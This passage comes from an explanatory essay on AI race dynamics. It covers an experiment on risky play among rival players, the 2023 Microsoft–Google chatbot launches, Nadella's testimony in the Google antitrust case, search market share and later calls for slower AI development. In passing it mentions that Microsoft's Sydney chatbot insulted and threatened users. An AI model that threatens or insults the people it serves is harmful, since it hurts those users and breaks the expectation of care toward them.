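Neither of the researchers' main predictions came true. They expected players to be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but from the second round on, players chose Unsafe about 56% of the time in both versions. They also expected people's general appetite for risk, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, to predict Unsafe play, and it did not. In the 10% version, which the researchers added later, players chose Unsafe 64% of the time over the same rounds. The difference is statistically significant in a simple comparison but not in regressions that control for age, sex, nationality and attitude to risk. The groups were rather different, with South Africans making up 69% of players in the 10% version and 23% in the 60% version, and the researchers ran the versions in different months.

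The finding in the title comes from an exploratory analysis that the researchers did after their predictions had failed. They looked at 2,888 decisions by 338 players to see what came before an Unsafe choice. The clearest pattern was that players copied their rivals. In the simpler regressions, the odds that a player would choose Unsafe were more than twice as high if the rival had just done so. Players who opened with Unsafe also tended to keep choosing it.

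The evidence for an effect of falling behind is much weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, the one further behind was more likely to switch to Unsafe, but the p-values in the two fullest regressions were 0.048 and 0.113, on either side of the usual 0.05 threshold. After a player's own Unsafe move, the estimates reverse, and being further ahead goes with more Unsafe play. Being ahead may not cause all of this, since people who like to play Unsafe get ahead by doing it. Still, the paper's title makes a stronger claim than the results support. The evidence for the copying effect is stronger, although its p-value is also just above the threshold, at 0.057, in a different type of regression that the researchers had planned from the start.

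Fernández Domingos and Han also simulated a population of players who tend to imitate whoever earns more. With a maximum risk of 10%, the strategy of always choosing Unsafe spread. At 60%, the winning strategy was to open with Unsafe and then copy the rival, and at 90% it was to open with Safe and then copy the rival. So a high enough risk can favour a cautious start even in a race, but players then stay cautious only if their rivals do. These results assume that earnings strongly influence whom players imitate. The version of the simulation that best matched the volunteers' behaviour needed far more randomness.

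### From volunteers to companies

In February 2023 Microsoft was far behind Google in search, with about 3% of the market, but slightly ahead in chatbots thanks to OpenAI. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* notes that the bigger the front-runner's lead in a continuing race, the less reason it has to trade safety for speed. This gives some reason to expect a company that has fallen behind to take risks to catch up, and Microsoft may fit this description in search. But Google was behind in chatbots, so the same theory could explain haste at either company, which makes it a weak explanation of both.

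The copying result applies better to the companies. Players in the experiment saw each other's last move, much as Google could see ChatGPT and new Bing, and Google's release of Bard looks like the same kind of response. If firms behave like the players, a company that releases a half-tested product makes its competitor more likely to do the same. Nadella did not mention that risk when he spoke of making Google dance. However, the players could see directly whether a rival had been unsafe, while Google could see that Microsoft had released a chatbot but not how much Microsoft had tested it first.

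Companies may also behave differently from people playing for a couple of pounds, because they have lawyers, reputations and review boards, and can lose customers. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield point out in their cooperation paper that markets reward safety when buyers can judge it, and that buyers of AI usually can't. Sydney was an exception because anybody could see that it was insulting people. Microsoft acted within days, but it would not have faced the same pressure over a flaw that users couldn't notice.

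In the experiment, a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas users received Sydney's threats. The volunteers chose Unsafe more than half the time, and a company that passes part of the damage on to others has less reason to be careful than they had.

The biggest limitation is that every volunteer had a rival. Fernández Domingos and Han varied the penalty for recklessness but not the competition, so their experiment cannot show that people would have played more safely alone. Testing the claim that Nadella's critics make would require another group of players who develop the same technology under the same risks, but without a rival.

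## What Nadella said later, and what happened in search

On 2 October 2023, eight months after the launch, Nadella testified for the government in the US Justice Department's lawsuit against Google. The department had accused Google of illegally protecting a monopoly in search, mainly by paying Apple and other companies to make Google the default search engine on phones and in browsers. A government lawyer questioned Nadella about the dance remark. In his testimony, Nadella played down what AI could do for Bing and said it might even strengthen Google.

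### The testimony

Adam Severt, for the Justice Department, began by asking why Nadella wanted to compete with Google. According to Pierce (2023), in *Satya Nadella tells a court that Bing is worse than Google*, the reason was money. Nadella said he had thought of Windows and Office as attractive businesses "until I saw search". Severt later brought up the comment about making Google dance. Axios' *Microsoft CEO decries "vicious cycle" of Google search dominance* has the fullest version of Nadella's reply, in which he called the comment "the exuberance of someone who has like 3% share" and who hoped for 3.5%.

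Other accounts word Nadella's answer slightly differently. Search Engine Land's *Microsoft CEO* has "that's called exuberance", and Slaiman and Phillips, who watched the trial for the advocacy group Public Knowledge, have "early exuberance". The court banned electronic devices, so small differences are unsurprising. Pierce connects the answer to the dance remark, as do Slaiman and Phillips, while Axios connects it more loosely to Nadella's earlier comments about ChatGPT upending search. None of them reports that Nadella was asked about the race remark.

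Nadella admitted in his testimony that he had been too hopeful about Microsoft's chances, but he did not say that he regretted putting pressure on Google or releasing new Bing so quickly. The testimony is therefore not evidence that he had stopped believing in the race.

He also explained why he expected Google to stay ahead. More searches give a search engine's engineers more data for improving its results, and better results attract more users and advertisers. Bing had too few searches to benefit, and Nadella called its position a "vicious cycle". He thought Bing could escape by becoming the default search engine on Apple's devices. He said Microsoft would have been willing to hide the Bing brand, lose up to $15 billion a year and let Apple keep all the economic gain to make that happen.

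AI could make the cycle worse in two ways. Google's default contracts would still bring it most users, whatever new features Bing had. Language models also need large amounts of text, and Nadella said publishers were telling him that Google would pay for exclusive rights to theirs and that Microsoft would have to match the offer. Google had not commented on this claim, according to Search Engine Land. The US Department of Justice's *Plaintiffs’ Proposed Findings of Fact* (2024) cites Nadella's testimony that Microsoft's chatbot, Bing Chat, "absolutely" still relied on ordinary search.

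Microsoft had an obvious interest in this gloomy account, because Bing was the search engine best placed to pick up Google's defaults if the court took them away. John Schmidtlein, Google's lead lawyer, spent nearly two hours questioning Nadella about Microsoft's failures, from MSN Search in 1998 to Windows Phone, to argue that Bing was behind because Microsoft had managed it badly. Bing was the default on Windows computers and still had less than 20% of searches there. Nadella replied that this was far more than its low single-digit share on phones. The figures support both arguments, since the default helps Bing but most Windows users still search elsewhere.

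The week before, as Fortune (2023) reported, Google's lawyer Ken Smurzynski had introduced a document quoting Nadella's launch-day blog post, in which he said AI would "fundamentally change every software category", starting with search. By that autumn Google was emphasising AI's effect on search, as Microsoft had in February, because it wanted to show that AI let a search engine improve without huge amounts of user data. Mikhail Parakhin, the Microsoft executive on the stand, answered that AI, like driverless cars, was not quite ready.

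Nadella had a commercial reason to sound confident in February and another to sound beaten in October. The oath makes some difference, but mainly to his statements of fact, such as those about the offer to Apple, because being too pessimistic about the future is not perjury. His admission about exuberance is more credible than the rest because it was embarrassing. Thurrott's *Satya Nadella Testifies in U.S. v. Google* called it a "mea culpa" from a chief executive who had reorganised his whole company around the same technology.

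### Bing's share of search

At the launch, Microsoft valued each percentage point of the search advertising market at $2 billion. Companies spent over half a trillion dollars on digital advertising in 2022, about 40% of it on search, so the search market was about $200 billion and 1% of it was $2 billion. This is a share of advertising money, which can differ a lot from a share of searches. Microsoft's $12 billion from search and news advertising equaled about 6% of that market, although Bing had only about 3% of searches.

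The new chatbot did not visibly increase Bing's share of search in its first months. GeekWire reported StatCounter figures that put Bing slightly above 3% before the launch and at 3% in September 2023, with Google above 90%, but noted that Microsoft had disputed such figures in the past. Microsoft's Yusuf Mehdi said Bing had gained share but published no data to show it. Nadella was less positive in court, calling even the downloads of the new Bing app "interesting but not … something you write home about", as quoted in *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella takes the stand against Google* (Naishadham, 2023).

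Three years later, Bing had grown. Colorlib gives StatCounter's figures for September 2026 as 5.3% worldwide and 9.9% in the United States, against 89.9% and 85.2% for Google. Monthly figures fluctuate, so averages are safer. Searchlab's *Search engine market share statistics 2026* (2026), for example, puts Google back at 91.05% worldwide in October. MPG ONE's *Search Engine Market Share Statistics (2010 to 2026)* calculates averages of 4.85% for Bing and 90.42% for Google over the first nine months of 2026. Google's yearly average has stayed between 89.81% and 92.63% since 2010, with the low in 2014, long before the current chatbots.

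Bing has gained about two points, four times the half point that Nadella joked about in court. If advertising money followed searches, that would be worth about $4 billion a year by Microsoft's 2023 estimate, less than a third of the yearly loss Nadella was willing to accept to make Bing the default on Apple's devices. AI may not explain all of the growth, since Colorlib attributes it to Microsoft's Edge browser as well as to Copilot, the name Microsoft later gave its AI assistant.

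These figures fit the warning in *The AI Risk Spectrum* that companies can race and end up in roughly the same relative positions. Google still has about nine in ten searches. But the figures only compare search engines with one another, so they leave out people who asked ChatGPT instead of searching.

### What the court decided about AI

Judge Amit Mehta ruled in August 2024 that Google was an illegal monopolist. AI mattered to that ruling because a court has to define a market before it can say a company monopolises it. If people could replace a search engine with a chatbot, Google's share of the market would be smaller. The US Department of Justice argued that chatbots were not a substitute because they were slow, often wrong and up to a year out of date, and because the ones from Google and Microsoft got their facts from search. "AI may someday fundamentally alter search, but not anytime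 soon", Mehta wrote, in a passage quoted by MLex.

When Mehta had to choose the remedies a year later, generative AI had become a central issue. "The emergence of GenAI changed the course of this case", he wrote in the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025). No witness at the first trial, including Nadella, had testified that AI chatbots were a near-term threat to search engines, but the first witness at the remedies hearing did. Mehta still found that no existing rival had taken share from Google and that chatbots were "not yet close to replacing" search engines.

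The evidence in the opinion is mixed. Eddy Cue of Apple testified that Google searches in Apple's Safari browser had fallen for the first time in 22 years, perhaps because of chatbots. But Google's searches in the United States had risen by 1.5 to 2% since it introduced AI Overviews, which are AI-written summaries on the results page. New Bing had offered much the same thing in February 2023, so the idea Nadella launched against Google may well have helped Google more than Bing.

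His testimony therefore holds up well for search engines but much less well for chatbots. Nadella had told the court that "defaults are the only thing that matter" in changing what users do, yet ChatGPT became enormous without the default position that Google had on phones. Google estimated in March 2025 that people sent ChatGPT 1.2 billion queries a day and its own Gemini app about 140 million. Microsoft's partner OpenAI put its own share of the US chatbot market at about 85% in December 2024, with 7% for Gemini and 3% for Anthropic's Claude. Microsoft's Copilot and the start-up Perplexity shared the rest.

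Mehta banned Google from making exclusive contracts for Search, Chrome, Google Assistant or Gemini, and ordered it to share some search data with qualified competitors. He let it keep Chrome and continue paying for placement. He intended the restrictions partly to stop Google from extending its dominance in search to AI.

### Why competition lawyers welcome the rivalry

The same opinion describes the AI industry in terms that a safety writer could quote with alarm. Sissie Hsiao, who had run the Gemini app at Google, testified that she had not seen "a more fierce competition ever" in more than twenty years in technology. Another witness said the top labs were "always leapfrogging each other". Google had a reason to elicit this testimony, because it was asking the court to leave a competitive industry alone. But OpenAI's witness also called the competition strong, and Mehta accepted the point.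 He cited new entrants, plentiful capital and constant competition to lead in quality as signs of a healthy market.

In the antitrust case against Google, Mehta found that the company's contracts had "froze[n]" search for more than a decade, since rivals who could not reach users had little reason to invest. Google could collect monopoly profits without fear that anyone would displace it. Competition law is meant to encourage challengers that force such a company to improve its product. On this view, the dance remark, which Yudkowsky took as a sign of a world gone mad, describes something good for consumers. The Reason Foundation's *Google avoids court-ordered breakup as AI revitalizes competition* takes this view of the AI companies.

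Both sides can be right, because they are worried about different problems. Customers can see prices, speed and many of the wrong answers, so a company that does badly on these loses business. Google's head of search, Elizabeth Reid, testified that the company's chatbot made errors and that "we have to be thoughtful about how we roll it out". Competition does much less to prevent the hidden faults and harm to outsiders that worry safety writers. Mehta's findings about competition in AI cover accuracy and other technical benchmarks, but not how long companies test a model before release. That was not his job, but an industry could therefore pass his test easily and still be in a race to the bottom.

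A monopoly would not necessarily be safer either. A company without rivals can take its time, but it can also ignore complaints. Ending one company's dominance may simply change which companies are racing. Naishadham points out that the government's case against Microsoft in the 1990s helped give Google the chance to compete.

The two views do conflict over policy. Competition law makes it easier for new companies to enter, and each new developer must also agree before all of them can slow down. An agreement among rivals to release products later also looks much like the collusion that competition law exists to prevent, because companies that agree to compete less usually harm their customers. A government limit that binds every company largely avoids this problem. So when a chief executive says he favours a slower pace, it matters whether he means a rule, a private agreement or only his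 own company's good intentions.

### A different tone in 2025 and 2026

By the end of 2025, Microsoft's leaders were talking about AI rivalry differently. In December Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, objected that "race" was the wrong metaphor. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for AI development to slow down, and Nadella welcomed "deliberate pacing" in response. The next month Nadella told the news site Semafor that early success in AI means little.

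Suleyman's objection has some merit. A race has a finishing line and a winner, and the contest Nadella announced in 2023 has produced neither. Bing gained a little, Google kept its dominance, and OpenAI built a business with ChatGPT alongside both of them. But race dynamics can continue indefinitely without a finishing line, and replacing the metaphor would not remove the competitive pressure.

"Deliberate pacing" is the more important statement, because it means limiting how fast AI capabilities grow so that safety work can keep up. Nadella rejected calls for a halt in May 2023, but pacing is milder than a halt, so he has not strictly contradicted himself. Still, he promised in Redmond to "move fast" and now accepts, at least in principle, that the industry can move too fast.

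Microsoft's commercial position had changed as well. At the launch it had OpenAI's best model before its competitors did. By the end of 2024 Copilot had at most 5% of the US chatbot market by OpenAI's count, and Microsoft was still licensing models from OpenAI for Bing and Copilot, though it used others too. A company in that position loses less than the leaders do if the most advanced models arrive more slowly. It also has good reason to say that an early lead means little. But Nadella's experience supports that claim, since Microsoft's early lead in February 2023 did not last.

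Both explanations are probably partly true. A third is that AI systems were far more capable in 2026 than in 2023, so a person whose attitude to risk had never changed could reasonably have become more cautious. The writer at 80,000 Hours expected companies to become more cautious as their systems grew more dangerous. Nadella's 2023 rule about keeping humans in charge also allows for more caution as AI does more work by itself.

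We can't tell from Nadella's words which explanation matters most, because in both 2023 and 2026 they suited Microsoft's interests at the time. A decision against those interests would be better evidence than welcoming somebody else's proposal, which requires Microsoft to give up very little. Commercial interest would be a much poorer explanation if Microsoft supported a binding limit that delayed one of its own products, or held back a model while a competitor released one.
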